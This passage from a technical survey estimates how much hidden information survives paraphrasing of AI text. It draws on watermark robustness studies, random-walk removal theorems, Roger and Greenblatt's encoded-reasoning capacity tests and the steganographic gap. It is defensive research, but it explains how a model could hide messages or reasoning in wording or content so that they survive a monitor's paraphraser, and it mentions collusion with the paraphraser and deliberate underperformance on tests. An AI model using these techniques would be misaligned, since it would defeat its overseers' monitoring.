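| OpenMark | Best of eight, with the detector | 200 | 3% | 1% | 0.004 |

DenMark's figure is the average of the nine combinations. The passages are about 0.7 to 1.3 KB long, so the last column is also roughly the rate in bits per KB.

A sender can combine these fractions of a bit over many passages. For example, suppose ten passages are either all marked or all unmarked, and the receiver decides that they are marked if the detector flags at least two. At DMark's rates after paraphrasing by GPT-5-nano, the receiver would recognise 99% of the marked sets and misjudge 0.4% of the unmarked ones, if the detector's results are independent across passages. With an efficient code, a 30-bit message would need a little over 100 passages at these rates, but nearly 8,000 at 0.004 bits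 per passage.

### Why more information survives than these figures show

The bits in the table are a lower bound on the information that survives paraphrasing, for several reasons. The first is that the detection threshold is strict. Watermark researchers keep false alarms rare because a false alarm can mean accusing a person of passing off machine-written text as their own. A receiver of hidden messages can accept more of them. If DMark's detector allows 5% false alarms, it catches 80.2% of the texts that GPT-5-nano paraphrased, and the information from the same paraphrases rises from 0.29 to 0.48 bits.

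A receiver who used the score itself instead of a yes-or-no result would learn even more. In the Pegasus test, a threshold with a 1% false alarm rate would give the receiver only about 0.01 bits per text. But the paraphrases scored more than one standard deviation above unmarked texts on average, and if the scores are normally distributed, that difference would give the receiver about 0.2 bits per text.

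The 3% rate for the paraphraser with access to the detector may be misleading for a similar reason. Xue and colleagues set their threshold using ordinary human writing. An unmarked text would also score unusually low if the same paraphraser picked the lowest-scoring of eight versions of it. A receiver who knew about this selection could lower the threshold to account for it, and would probably learn more than 0.004 bits.

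An on-off watermark also wastes most of the capacity. In the example with 30% of the excess left, 56% of the tokens in the paraphrase are green instead of 50%. A detector with 1% false alarms would catch 26% of such 200-token texts, which is worth 0.12 bits. Now suppose the sender can favour either the green or the red tokens at each position, and so send a 1 or a 0. After paraphrasing, each token agrees with the sender's choice 56% of the time. Treated as a binary symmetric channel, each token carries

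1 − h(0.56) = 0.0104 bits,

which adds up to 2.1 bits over 200 tokens, or 2.3 bits per KB. That is 17 times what the detector's answer conveys, from the same faint bias. It is also close to the 3 bits per KB that Roger and Greenblatt measured as the upper end for their schemes, though the agreement depends on the assumed 30%.

Finally, most of these watermarks use only the wording, and a sender could put information into the content as well.

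### Watermarks that carry a message

A multi-bit watermark is closer to a covert channel, because the receiver has to recover a message. *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares several designs. In some, the hash function takes the message as an input, so every message has its own green lists. The receiver has to try all possible messages and see which fits best, which is impractical for a 64-bit message because there are about 18 quintillion possibilities.

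A faster design divides the message into blocks and puts one in each token. With blocks of two bits, the program splits the vocabulary into four parts and boosts the part whose number matches the block. The receiver finds the most common part for each block. But boosting only a quarter of the vocabulary pushes the model towards worse words, so Xu and colleagues' own method always boosts at least half. It splits the vocabulary into as many parts as the message has bits, then boosts every part whose bit has the more common value. For the message 110111, it boosts the five parts that stand for a 1. The receiver counts the tokens in each part and sorts the parts into a frequent group and a rare one.

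In all these designs, the more bits a text carries, the less evidence there is for each one. Suppose a simple scheme spreads 64 bits over a 640-token text, ten tokens per bit, and each token agrees with its bit 70% of the time. A majority vote then recovers 90% of the bits correctly. If paraphrasing leaves 30% of the excess over the 50% expected by chance, each token agrees with its bit only 56% of the time, and the majority vote recovers 64%.

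Researchers call this share the bit accuracy. Guessing gives 50%, so a bit accuracy slightly above that looks like failure, and for someone trying to identify a user it would be. But a bit that comes out right with probability a still carries 1 − h(a) bits of information:

| Bit accuracy | Bits left per embedded bit | Bits left from 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.53 | 34 |
| 64% | 0.06 | 4 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 1.9 |
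| 53% | 0.003 | 0.2 |

These values are calculated on the assumption that errors affect each bit independently. A paraphraser that reduced bit accuracy to 60% would still leave more information in the text than any on-off watermark can carry in unparaphrased text. To use that remaining capacity, the sender would have to use most of the 64 bits for error correction.

The same average bit accuracy can also occur with a much larger leak. Suppose a paraphraser leaves one text in five untouched and completely scrambles the rest. The average bit accuracy is again 60%, since a fifth of the texts have 100% and the others 50%. But a fifth of the 64-bit messages arrive intact, so a code across many texts could deliver about 12 bits per text instead of 1.9. The uneven results that Ng and colleagues got with Pegasus suggest that this is realistic. To estimate a leak, a defender would need to know how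 bit accuracy varies from text to text, as well as the average.

### What proofs about edits cover

Some watermarks provably survive a certain amount of damage. Christ and Gunn introduced one in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024). An ordinary error-correcting code adds redundancy, which gives its codewords a pattern that anyone can look for. A pseudorandom code's codewords look like random bits to anyone who has realistic computing power but no key, while someone with the key can recognise and decode them even after errors. If a program uses these codewords in place of the random numbers that a language model uses to pick its tokens, no efficient test can distinguish the marked text from the model's normal output without the key.

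Under the cryptographic assumptions behind these codes, a defender who only inspects the text (a passive warden) cannot detect the hidden messages, even when they are robust enough to survive some damage.

Christ and Gunn proved that their watermark tolerates random substitutions and deletions at a constant rate, so a fixed share of a text can change however long the text is. But a paraphraser's changes aren't random. It may replace a whole sentence and leave the next alone, and it makes most of its changes where the wording can vary freely, which is also where the watermark's signal is.

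In DMark, Wu and colleagues report that the detector caught 83.6% of the texts when they randomly replaced 20% of the tokens, but only 51.2% when GPT-5-nano paraphrased the texts instead. Random replacement can ruin a text without weakening the watermark much, so a watermark that tolerates random edits may not survive a fluent paraphrase.

Error correction doesn't guarantee much robustness either. One of the three watermarks that Ng and colleagues attacked embeds a digital signature, which anyone can verify without a secret key, and protects it with an error-correcting code. Every attack, including swapping a few words, removed this watermark from every text. However, a signature is valid only if all of it is recovered correctly, so the detector ignores any partial evidence that remains, and a more tolerant receiver might still learn something from the altered texts.

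### What carries over to a defender

For someone who paraphrases text to close a covert channel, the clearest lesson is that one pass by a general-purpose model doesn't dispose of the wording. In the tests with GPT-5-nano and the Qwen models, the paraphraser had only to preserve the meaning, and roughly half or more of the signal remained in passages of 200 to 300 tokens. Rewriting more than once helps, as the results for OpenMark show. (Zhang and colleagues have even proved that an attacker can remove any watermark under certain assumptions.)

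Most defenders can't use the most effective attack, because choosing the version with the lowest score requires the detector. A defender who had the detector for a hidden code could read or block the messages instead. The rates after one rewrite and after three are a better guide to what a defender without the code can achieve.

Other differences favour the sender. A watermark must work in whatever text the user asks for without making it noticeably worse, so designers keep the bias small. When Wu and colleagues raised the bias δ from 2 to 5, DMark detected every text, but perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to another language model, more than doubled on answers to open questions. A model that hides information in its reasoning might use stranger wording, though this would risk attracting attention.

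Designers also want a watermark to survive any paraphraser, and most don't tune it to a particular one. The tests therefore don't show how much hidden information a sender could get through by adapting to the paraphraser.

Watermarks usually rely on a program that calculates exact hash values and adjusts the model's scores at every step, but hash-based patterns are hard for a model to learn by itself. Xue and colleagues trained models to imitate a green list, the set of tokens a watermark favors, and measured the chance that a marked text scores higher than an unmarked one, where 50% is guessing. When the list depended on one preceding token, the chance was 99% for the program's text and 84% for the trained model's. When it depended on two, the chance for the trained model's text was only 54%, even with a larger bonus added to the scores of green tokens.

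OpenMark did much better because its pattern could change along with the model during training until the model could learn it. A model can also learn a pattern from another model's writing. For each of their marked models, Te Lintelo and colleagues trained an ordinary model without experts on 40,000 of the marked model's texts. The detector flagged about 80% of the new models' texts, compared with less than 1.5% for models trained on unmarked text.

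Nearly all of these tests used continuations of web pages, answers to open questions or replies to general instructions, all of which can be worded well in many ways. A calculation or a proof leaves less choice of words, so it would probably carry less of this kind of signal per kilobyte, even before paraphrasing.

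## Whether repeated rewriting can remove any mark

Three rewrites weakened OpenMark's watermark more than one did, so enough rewriting might remove any hidden signal. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proved that it does, under certain assumptions. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested those assumptions and found that every text could still be traced to its origin after hundreds of rewrites. Both results can be right, because the theorem doesn't specify how many rewrites are enough.

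### A random walk over good texts

The attacker in the theorem doesn't know the key, or even what kind of watermark the text carries. The attack needs a rewriter that makes small random changes, such as replacing a few words, and a quality check that scores how well a text answers the prompt. It works as follows:

1. Score the original text.
2. Make a small random change.
3. Keep the new version if it scores at least as well as the original, and otherwise go back to the previous version.
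4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.

Each sufficiently good text can be represented as a point, with a line between two points if one change can turn either text into the other. The attacker moves along these lines at random, in what is called a random walk. Under the right conditions, the probability of being at each point settles to a fixed value that doesn't depend on where the walk began. These values, called the stationary distribution, depend on the rewriter and the quality check, neither of which depends on the watermark key. The detector therefore flags a text drawn from this distribution no more often than it flags unmarked text. If the detector's false alarm rate is f and the walk is within ε of the stationary distribution, the watermark is gone with probability at least 1 − f − ε.

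The proof requires that any good text can be turned into any other through a chain of small changes, with every intermediate text also good enough. The sequence of rewrites must not follow a fixed cycle, such as alternating between two groups of texts. The quality check must be reliable, and the rewriter's changes must pass it reasonably often. In the basic version of the theorem, Zhang and colleagues assume these conditions only for texts of at least median quality, so the attack is guaranteed to work on only about half of all originals.

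### Mixing time

The walk's mixing time, for a tolerance ε, is the smallest number of steps t after which its distribution is within ε of the stationary one, whatever the starting text. The distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. After t steps, a receiver guessing which of two equally likely texts the walk began from will be right with probability at most 1/2 + ε.

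Suppose the lazy colleague at the hotel rewrites the same tip repeatedly. Each time, he leaves the sentence alone with probability one half and otherwise picks one of its four phrasings at random. After one round, 0.45 bits of information about the clerk's wording remain. This falls to 0.12 bits after two rounds, 0.03 bits after three and about two millionths of a bit after ten. For a tolerance of 0.01, the mixing time is seven rounds. But the colleague never changes the place, so the clerk's choice of place still carries 2 bits after any number of rounds. The 16 possible sentences form four groups, and rewriting never turns a sentence from one group into a sentence from another, so the theorem doesn't apply to the whole set.

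Zhang and colleagues use a standard bound:

t(ε) ≤ O( 1/(1 − g) × log(1/(π_min ε)) ).

Here π_min is the stationary probability of the least likely text, and g is the second-largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of the table of step probabilities. In the long run, g is roughly the share of the starting text's influence that survives each step. For the colleague's choice of phrasing, g is 1/2. If g is very close to 1, the walk may need very many steps.

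### Keeping the quality but losing the meaning

The walk has to preserve the text's quality but not its meaning. If the prompt asks for an essay, the walk can end at any other essay that would get the same grade. Zhang and colleagues explain that their result depends on being free to change the meaning. When a model writes a story, it can hide a mark in the characters' names and appearance, and it may be impossible to remove the mark without changing those details.

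A fully mixed walk therefore removes the sender's choice of content, which even an ideal paraphraser has to pass on. But it also removes everything useful in the text that the quality check doesn't test for. Applied to a reasoning trace, it would produce some other good trace for the same problem, and the defender might as well have asked another model to write one. (Even a fully mixed walk would let a sender signal by writing well or badly, because the original's score sets the standard for the walk. A fixed standard would prevent this.)

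Zhang and colleagues attacked three text watermarks, mostly in passages of about 200 tokens. A small model repeatedly replaced short stretches of the text, and a reward model, with GPT-3.5 as a second check, rejected changes that made the text worse. After 200 to 300 steps, average detection scores had fallen from 3.5–8.2 to 0.7–1.6. GPT-4 judged the texts from successful attacks to be nearly as good as the originals. The small model could not have written such texts by itself, since GPT-4 strongly preferred the original model's text to all 40 of the small model's unaided attempts.

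However, unmarked text scores zero on average, so about a fifth to a quarter of the signal remained. The walks had removed enough of it to defeat the detector, but they had not fully mixed. Zhang and colleagues also used the detector's score to decide when to stop, which a defender facing an unknown code can't do.

### Tracing a text to its origin

Nobody can calculate g for realistic texts, because the table of step probabilities would need a row for every acceptable text. Harel-Canada and colleagues therefore tested for mixing indirectly. They took two responses to the same prompt, started a walk from one of them, and saved about ten versions along the way. For each saved version, they gave a language model both responses and asked which one the version came from. They asked twice, swapping the order of the responses. The test counted as a success only if the model answered correctly both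 times for every version.

The responses averaged about 650 words and carried one of three watermarks. The walks used seven kinds of rewriting:

| What each step rewrites | Steps | Tests | Failures by the first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 1,000 | 720 | 0 |
| One word, chosen where many would fit | 1,000 | 720 | 0 |
| Six tokens in a row | 250 | 720 | 12 |
| One sentence | 150 | 720 | 38 |
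| Several parts of the text, with DIPPER | 100 | 421 | 2 |
| The whole text | 100 | 576 | 0 |
| One sentence, then the rest to match it | 100 | 678 | 1 |

The first model, Llama-3.1-70B, passed all but 53 of the 4,555 tests. GPT-4o passed all but four of those 53, and o3-mini-high passed the last four. The stronger models made little difference because Llama had already passed 98.8% of the tests. In every test it failed, Llama picked the right response in one order and the wrong one in the other. In a harder version with 500 sentence rewrites and very specific prompts, Llama failed 13 of 54 tests, but o3-mini-high again passed the last of them.

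The choice between two starting texts carries one bit, and that bit survived every time. The setup resembles a covert channel in which the sender and receiver have agreed on one text for 0 and another for 1, and a language model decodes the message. One bit in nearly 4 KB is a low rate, but a test with only two starting texts couldn't have shown a higher one. If the receiver could pick out the right text from 1,000 candidates, the same walk would carry about 10 bits.

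The test doesn't show that wording survived, however, because the two responses also differed in content. In one example, both were essays on space exploration, and after 108 sentence rewrites GPT-4o could no longer tell which one the text came from. But the text still described NASA's Artemis program as a mission to the Moon by 2024 that might find helium-3, a description found in only one of the original essays. Harel-Canada and colleagues remark that this makes the answer trivial for a human. Even an ideal paraphraser would have kept those facts. To isolate wording, the test would have to start from two paraphrases of the same text.

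The sentence rewriter paraphrased, and the whole-text rewriter had to preserve the meaning, so repeated rewriting with either one may never produce a text with different content. The single-word rewriter could change the content gradually, but 1,000 replacements at random positions in a 650-word text would miss about a fifth of the words.

### How often the watermarks disappeared

Harel-Canada and colleagues also measured how often the walks removed the watermark, counting a success when the final detection score was less than two standard deviations above the average for unmarked text. The walks succeeded 26% of the time, averaged over the 21 combinations of watermark and rewriter. Ten volunteers then compared up to 20 successful rewrites from each combination with the originals, and judged about 60% of the rewrites to be worse. The average success rate was about 10% when counting only rewrites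 at least as good as the original.

These averages understate what a determined attacker could do, because an attacker would choose the best rewriter available. Rewriting one sentence at a time removed one of the watermarks from 75% of texts, or 49% after human review. (The paper's tables are inconsistent about which watermark this was.) After review, no rewriter removed the most resistant watermark, Adaptive, from more than 18% of texts.

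Unreliable quality checks explain some of the damage. To test them, Harel-Canada and colleagues collected 795 human comparisons between rewritten texts and their originals. The best check, a version of GPT-4o trained on some of these comparisons, reached an F1 score of 77%. About a quarter of the rewritten texts it approved were worse than the originals, and such errors can accumulate over a long walk. This check was also too expensive for such long walks, so the removal experiments used a cheaper one with an F1 score of 70%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones may do better, which is why Zhang and colleagues argue that progress in AI will favour the attacker.

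### Why the theorem and the experiment can both be right

Suppose the good texts form two equally large groups, and each step has one chance in 100,000 of crossing from one to the other. Every text can be reached from every other, so the theorem applies. After 1,000 steps, a receiver who can recognise the groups will identify the starting group correctly 99% of the time. After 500,000 steps, the receiver will do hardly better than chance. An experiment with 1,000 steps would therefore find little loss of information about the starting group, even though the theorem is true.

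There might also be no path between some good texts that passes the quality check at every step. Harel-Canada and colleagues ask how small changes could turn *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* without producing a muddled mixture that fails the check. Zhang and colleagues argue that a watermark needs a large set of good outputs to choose from, so where watermarking is possible, the walk should have many texts to move between. But a large set can still consist of separate groups that small changes can't connect. The experiment can't show whether the walk mixes slowly or never mixes.

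Larger steps might cross the gaps, but the quality check rejects more of them. In total, 80% of single-word changes passed, compared with only 36% of DIPPER's paraphrases, which each took over three minutes to produce.

Removing a watermark is also easier than removing all trace of the starting text. In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, many texts lost their watermark, but a language model could still identify where they came from. The detector tests for one statistical pattern, which can disappear long before the walk has mixed. The traceability result matters more for defending against covert channels, because a sender can hide information in any feature that survives rewriting.

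### Walks that preserve what a program does

A walk can rewrite program code without changing what the program does at any step, by renaming variables, adding or deleting comments, and inserting instructions that never run. In *Disappearing Ink*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that the assumptions of the 2023 theorem don't suit code. They prove instead that if every change is reversible and the walk sometimes does nothing, the programs divide into separate classes. The walk never leaves the class it starts in, but its result eventually stops depending on which program in that class it started from.

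After enough steps, a receiver can therefore learn only the class, so the number of classes limits how much the sender can communicate, just as the number of meanings does with an ideal paraphraser. But two programs that do the same job may be in different classes, for instance if they use different algorithms and no sequence of permitted changes can turn one into the other. The choice of algorithm could then carry a message, even though it doesn't affect the program's output.

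The theorem alone doesn't guarantee that a watermark will disappear, because the detector might flag some classes more often than others. *Disappearing Ink* reports an experiment on 1,620 strongly marked Python programs, with 30 walks of 100 steps from each. For 1,557 programs, a statistical test found no significant difference between the resulting scores and those expected of unmarked code. The test rejected the other 63, but it would reject about 81 by chance even if every watermark were gone. With only 30 results per program, the test could miss a small remaining bias.

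Ordinary tools for making code hard to read had a similar effect, bringing detection close to guessing in all but nine of 1,280 results. Walks in prose were much less effective, probably because renaming a variable in code changes it everywhere it appears, and a change that can't alter the program's behaviour doesn't need a quality check. The watermarks in these tests also depended on exact token sequences, which such changes break up.

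### Paraphrasing in circles

Language models that repeatedly paraphrase their own output often return to earlier wordings. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase English sentences 15 times in a row. The models tended to alternate between two versions, so each paraphrase resembled the one from two rounds earlier. For GPT-4o-mini, the average similarity between paraphrases two rounds apart was 0.83, where 1 means identical. The pattern persisted when the researchers varied the prompt, switched between models or raised the temperature. Their procedure encouraged repetition by keeping the most probable of ten candidates each time, and choosing a candidate at random weakened the cycle.

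If all wordings of a sentence lead to the same two versions, repeated paraphrasing has much the same effect as replacing the sentence with a standard wording, and it removes most of the information the sender hid in the phrasing. If different wordings lead to different pairs, some of that information survives however many rounds the defender runs. Wang and colleagues didn't test which happens, but they found that each text became easier to predict from its paraphrase as the rounds went on. A round can't remove more information than the uncertainty it creates about its input, so later rounds could remove less hidden information than the first few.

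## Measurements of hidden capacity in paraphrased reasoning

The figure of 3 bits per KB comes from Roger and Greenblatt, who hid messages in language models' written answers. Unlike most watermark studies, theirs measured how much of the hidden information a receiver could recover from a paraphrase. They concluded that paraphrasing could make encoded reasoning "mostly useless". Later experiments have found higher rates, and signals that paraphrasing barely affects.

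### How Roger and Greenblatt measured capacity

In each trial, a sender received a question and a random string of bits, and wrote an answer that hid the bits. A paraphraser rewrote the answer, and a receiver tried to recover the bits from the rewritten version. GPT-4 then compared both versions with a reference answer to check whether hiding the bits or paraphrasing the answer had lowered its quality.

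Roger and Greenblatt took about 250 questions each from AlpacaEval, which contains varied instructions, many of them open-ended, and AQUA-RAT, which contains multiple-choice mathematics questions that a model can solve step by step. For the mathematics questions, they ignored the final answer and judged only how good the written reasoning looked.

They tested six schemes. Two were multi-bit watermarks, which need access to a model's token probabilities, so they ran on a small open model, Llama 2 7B. In the other four, GPT-4 or GPT-3.5-Turbo followed instructions to hide between 4 and 30 bits, either in the opening of the answer, in an irrelevant detail, or wherever the model chose. Their defence requires a paraphraser weaker than the sender. The paraphraser was always GPT-3.5-Turbo, so only the tests with GPT-4 as the sender met this requirement.

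To convert the results into bits, they counted the fraction f of messages that the receiver recovered perfectly. For messages of n bits, their formula for the capacity is

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)).

The formula assumes that a message either arrives intact or is replaced by one of the 2ⁿ − 1 wrong messages, all equally likely. Together, the subtracted terms give the receiver's remaining uncertainty about whether it has the right message and, if not, which one the sender chose. For long messages, C is roughly fn.

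The formula gives 2 bits per answer whether the receiver recovers 8% of 30-bit messages or 71% of 4-bit messages. The first case is worse for someone protecting a 30-bit password, because about one answer in twelve reveals the whole password.

Messages can also arrive partly intact, and the formula then gives too low a figure. Suppose each bit of a 30-bit message independently has a 90% chance of surviving. The whole message arrives only 4% of the time, so the formula gives about 1 bit, but the true mutual information is 16 bits. For random messages, the formula always gives the lowest mutual information compatible with the success rate. Roger and Greenblatt therefore tried two other estimates that take partly correct messages into account, and report that the choice of method made little difference.

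### Under 2 bits per answer

Before paraphrasing, some schemes hid several bits per answer with no noticeable loss of quality. After paraphrasing, less than 2 bits per answer survived in almost every case. Only the two schemes in which the model chose its own way to hide 30 bits retained more than 1 bit, and they also reduced answer quality the most.

In a post about the paper, Roger and Greenblatt gave the length of the mathematics answers as around 750 bytes, so 2 bits per answer is a little under 3 bits per KB. Average lengths ranged from about 750 to 1,310 bytes, depending on the model and the questions. At 1,310 bytes, 2 bits per answer would be about 1.5 bits per KB.

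Llama 2's answers averaged 521 bits of entropy on the mathematics questions and 783 bits on AlpacaEval, calculated by adding up the uncertainty about each next token. Two bits is less than 0.4% of either figure, but most of the gap is entropy that the senders never tried to use. The prompted senders hid at most 30 bits per answer, so the experiment doesn't show how much of a far denser message would have survived.

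The limit of 3 bits per KB also holds only if the paraphraser knows what question the text answers and something discourages the sender from writing answers that appear to contain a code.

### Context-aware paraphrasing

Roger and Greenblatt's context-aware paraphraser sees the question and keeps only what is relevant to it. On the mathematics questions, it removed substantially more hidden information than the plain paraphraser, especially from schemes that relied on irrelevant details. After this paraphrasing, only the two 30-bit schemes still transmitted a non-negligible amount.

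A paraphraser that knows the question could ignore the sender's text and write its own answer. That would remove the hidden message, but also any benefit from using a stronger model. To test for this, Roger and Greenblatt had GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrase GPT-4's reasoning on the mathematics questions. The paraphrases kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5-Turbo's own answers, and did better than new reasoning that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote with GPT-4's final answer as a hint. The paraphraser was therefore passing on useful content from GPT-4, and a sender can hide information in that content.

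Even a paraphraser that may delete suspicious details has to recognise them. Suppose the receiver and the paraphraser each spot a hidden message with probability q, independently of each other. The message gets through if the receiver spots it and the paraphraser doesn't, so the capacity is about

C ≈ nq(1 − q).

If each spots 90% of 30-bit messages, 2.7 bits per answer still get through. This is why Roger and Greenblatt added a second defence, in which GPT-3.5-Turbo rated how suspicious each answer looked and the sender lost points for high ratings. The check ruled out the most blatant high-capacity scheme. But when they let the sender take the check into account, it still got about 2 bits per answer through the paraphraser without a penalty.

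### Choices a paraphraser can't remake or doesn't understand

Roger and Greenblatt divide the failures of a weak paraphraser into two classes. In the first, the paraphraser understands a choice in the text but can't replace it. For instance, a strong model may illustrate an abstract idea with an unusual example. A weaker paraphraser may suspect that the choice carries a message but be unable to think of a different example that works. It may also be unable to replace a large prime number in a cryptographic program if it can't generate another.

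The second class consists of choices whose purpose the paraphraser can't determine. In a computer program, two successive function calls may work equally well in either order, or the order may be essential. Telling which can require a deep understanding of the rest of the code. A paraphraser that can't tell has to keep the original order, so that order can carry one bit of hidden information.

Both problems grow with the difference in ability between the sender and the paraphraser, so a more capable paraphraser would reduce them. But Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that while a weak paraphraser may miss important things, a strong one, such as a copy of the model under suspicion, might cooperate with the sender.

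They also consider a rewriter with more freedom than a paraphraser normally has. If a trace contains a 20-digit number that doesn't follow from anything else in the context, this rewriter could replace it with a random one. That would remove up to 66 bits of hidden information, but it would also break the reasoning if the number mattered.

Roger and Greenblatt suggest restricting the writer. An evaluator could penalise a model for using an obscure example when there is a standard one, or for using a prime that doesn't come from a common cryptographic library. Coding standards could also reduce the number of optional choices in a program. These restrictions leave the sender fewer free choices in which to hide information, so the paraphraser has less to remove, but they also discourage unusual choices that are better than the standard ones.

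### Why 3 bits per KB is neither a ceiling nor a floor

The figure may be too high for a real model, because the senders, like those in the steganography experiments, had help from outside programs or from schemes agreed in advance. A model hiding its own reasoning might have neither, and might have to decode it later in a very different context. In their post, Roger and Greenblatt add that people can spend hundreds of hours improving such schemes, and could keep the results out of a model's training data.

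The figure may also be too low, because it covers only six fairly simple schemes, most of which relied on prompting an existing model. A model trained for a long time on its own output might discover codes based on irregularities of language that people wouldn't think of.

Roger and Greenblatt also left out schemes aimed at the paraphraser itself, such as ones that manipulate it or exploit structures it happens not to rephrase. They reasoned that a developer could train a paraphraser against the finished model. But they tested a paraphraser without this training, against senders that weren't allowed to exploit its weaknesses. A developer who only prompts a model to paraphrase can't assume that senders will be limited in the same way. Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Despite Instructions*, found that paraphrasing disrupted hidden communication between AI agents, but that it could develop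 again through the paraphraser.

The experiment used models from 2023. Today's models are better at paraphrasing and probably also at hiding information, and the old results can't show which improvement has the larger effect on how much hidden information survives.

*Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy* (Shportko, 2026) reports a higher rate. Shportko used Claude Sonnet 4 to hide 3 bits in each sentence through the associations the sentence evokes. A receiver decoded 95.7% of the sentences correctly before paraphrasing and 54.8% afterwards, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Using Roger and Greenblatt's formula, Shportko reports a capacity of about 39 bits per KB before paraphrasing and 14 afterwards.

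These figures are doubtful because the calculation combines a message length per KB with a success rate per sentence. With both measured per sentence, the formula gives 2.6 bits per sentence before paraphrasing and 0.74 afterwards. The figure after paraphrasing would be about 11 bits per KB for sentences of 11 words, or 5 for sentences of 26 words. The test was also small, with 300 texts of one to six sentences, and models from a single family did the hiding, paraphrasing and reading. But even the lower estimate is above 3 bits per KB. A similar calculation gives about 16 bits per KB for the messages that Bai and colleagues hid in everyday conversation.

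Whether any of these rates is low enough depends on what the receiver could do with the information. Roger and Greenblatt propose measuring how many bits a dangerous act would require. For example, if at most 2 bits per KB survive and a model can read only 100 KB at once, it can read at most 200 hidden bits at a time. That might be too little to explain a complicated security flaw, but it is more than enough for a password.

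### The steganographic gap

Roger and Greenblatt could measure how much hidden information survived paraphrasing because they knew the code used to hide it. A defender examining a suspicious reasoning trace doesn't know the code and may have no innocent traces to compare it with. Anwar and colleagues instead propose measuring what the hidden information lets a model do.

They give the same text to two models. The receiver is the model that may know the code, and the sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. Both attempt a test task, such as answering a question, with and without the text. Write U for the best average score a model can achieve. The usefulness of text Z to the receiver, given the other information X in the task, is

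I_rec = U_rec(with X and Z) − U_rec(with X only),

and I_sen is the same quantity for the sentinel. The steganographic gap is the difference:

Δ = I_rec − I_sen.

Dividing by I_rec gives the normalised gap, 1 − I_sen/I_rec, which is the share of the text's usefulness to the receiver that the sentinel can't obtain.

In one experiment, a model had learned to use private codewords while tracking a series of coin flips. Reading its own trace raised its accuracy by 52 percentage points. The same trace raised the accuracy of a sentinel model that knew only some of the codewords by 37 points. The gap was 15 points, which gives a normalised gap of 0.29 when divided by the first model's gain. With a sentinel that knew none of the codewords, the normalised gap was 0.92.

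This measure can distinguish hidden information from information that anyone can read. Anwar and colleagues trained another model to summarize loan applications and then decide on the loans from the summaries. The tone of a summary came to indicate the right decision. A copy of the model without this training could read the tone just as well. Both made the right decision about 88% of the time, so there was no positive gap.

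The gap measures performance on a task, so it can't be read as a number of bits. A single bit that settles the answer can produce a large gap, and a long message unrelated to the test task produces none. The gap can also be zero if the hidden information is useful only when combined with a fact the test leaves out. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite set of test tasks, there is a hidden message that none of them would detect. In practice, the receiver might also perform badly on purpose.

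The gap can also overstate hidden information if the sentinel is worse at the task. In one test, a sentinel made the right decision on 48% of loan summaries, partly because they were in an unfamiliar style. When it first rewrote each summary in its own style, it got 65% right, so about a third of the original gap did not come from hidden information.

### A light and an aggressive paraphraser

Anwar and colleagues also used loan summaries to compare how different kinds of signal survive paraphrasing. They trained models to hide one bit in each summary and to accept or reject the application using only the summary. The hidden bit determined the correct decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only about 70% of the time. Before paraphrasing, the models used the hidden bit to decide correctly every time.

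The experiment used six signals, two in each of three classes, and two sets of instructions for the paraphraser. Under the light instructions, adapted from ones Anthropic had used for mathematical reasoning, the paraphraser had to keep all details in place. Under the aggressive instructions, it had to disrupt every possible hidden channel, including formatting, word choice and sentence structure, while preserving the meaning. Each cell below gives the share of correct decisions for the two signals in that class.

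| Where the signal is | After light paraphrasing | After aggressive paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Structure (formatting) | 100% and 96% | 61% and 74% |
| Wording | 84% and 50% | 38% and 52% |
| Content | 100% and 100% | 95% and 100% |

The light paraphraser fully disrupted only one of the six signals. The aggressive one disrupted all the signals in structure and wording, but had little or no effect on those in content, even though 68 to 83% of the two-word sequences in its paraphrases of the summaries with content signals were new. The theory predicts this result. One bit per summary is within Roger and Greenblatt's limit of 2 bits per answer, so the two results are compatible.

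A receiver that is wrong 62% of the time can reverse its decisions and be right 62% of the time, so the 38% in the table isn't better protection than 50%. Anwar and colleagues didn't retrain the receiver on paraphrased summaries. A retrained receiver might have recovered more, as the classifier in Utpala and colleagues' experiments did after training on paraphrases.

The aggressive paraphraser also damaged useful content. For each signal, a language model compared 100 originals with their paraphrases. It judged that the light paraphraser had preserved the content in 97% of cases and the aggressive one in 84%. The aggressive paraphraser turned "$11,457" into "more than $11,000" and "12 years" into "a decade and a half". In one case it presented annual expenses of $18,742 as monthly expenses.

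To see whether such errors mattered, Anwar and colleagues paraphrased 2,000 summaries with no hidden signal and gave them to a sentinel. Aggressive paraphrasing lowered the sentinel's overall accuracy only from 69% to 66%, but it biased the sentinel toward accepting applications. The share of bad applications that it correctly rejected fell from 67% to 59%, while the share of good ones that it correctly accepted rose from 71% to 74%. The paraphrases had used vague wording in place of details such as high expenses, which are reasons to reject an application.

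No paraphraser can avoid this conflict when the signal is in the content, because the message is part of what it has to preserve. For signals in structure and wording, the damage may be specific to the model and instructions that Anwar and colleagues used. A paraphraser can change the layout without confusing months with years, and a more careful model might make fewer such errors.

Their signals were also easier to use than any a model is likely to develop by itself. Each was a clear pattern the model had learned from examples, and a loan summary can present the same facts in many ways. Anwar and colleagues note that signals a model develops through trial and error may be noisier and more fragile.

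A paraphraser can also close the gap by making the hidden information readable. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to paraphrase the coin-flip traces, rewarding it for a small gap and penalising it if the receiver's answer changed. The trained paraphraser made the traces much more useful to the sentinel and kept them useful to the receiver, which almost eliminated the gap. This may be better than destroying the message, since someone overseeing the model's reasoning can now see what it was. But the training needed a receiver that understood the code and a task on which the code made a difference, and a defender may have neither.

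### What paraphrasing costs

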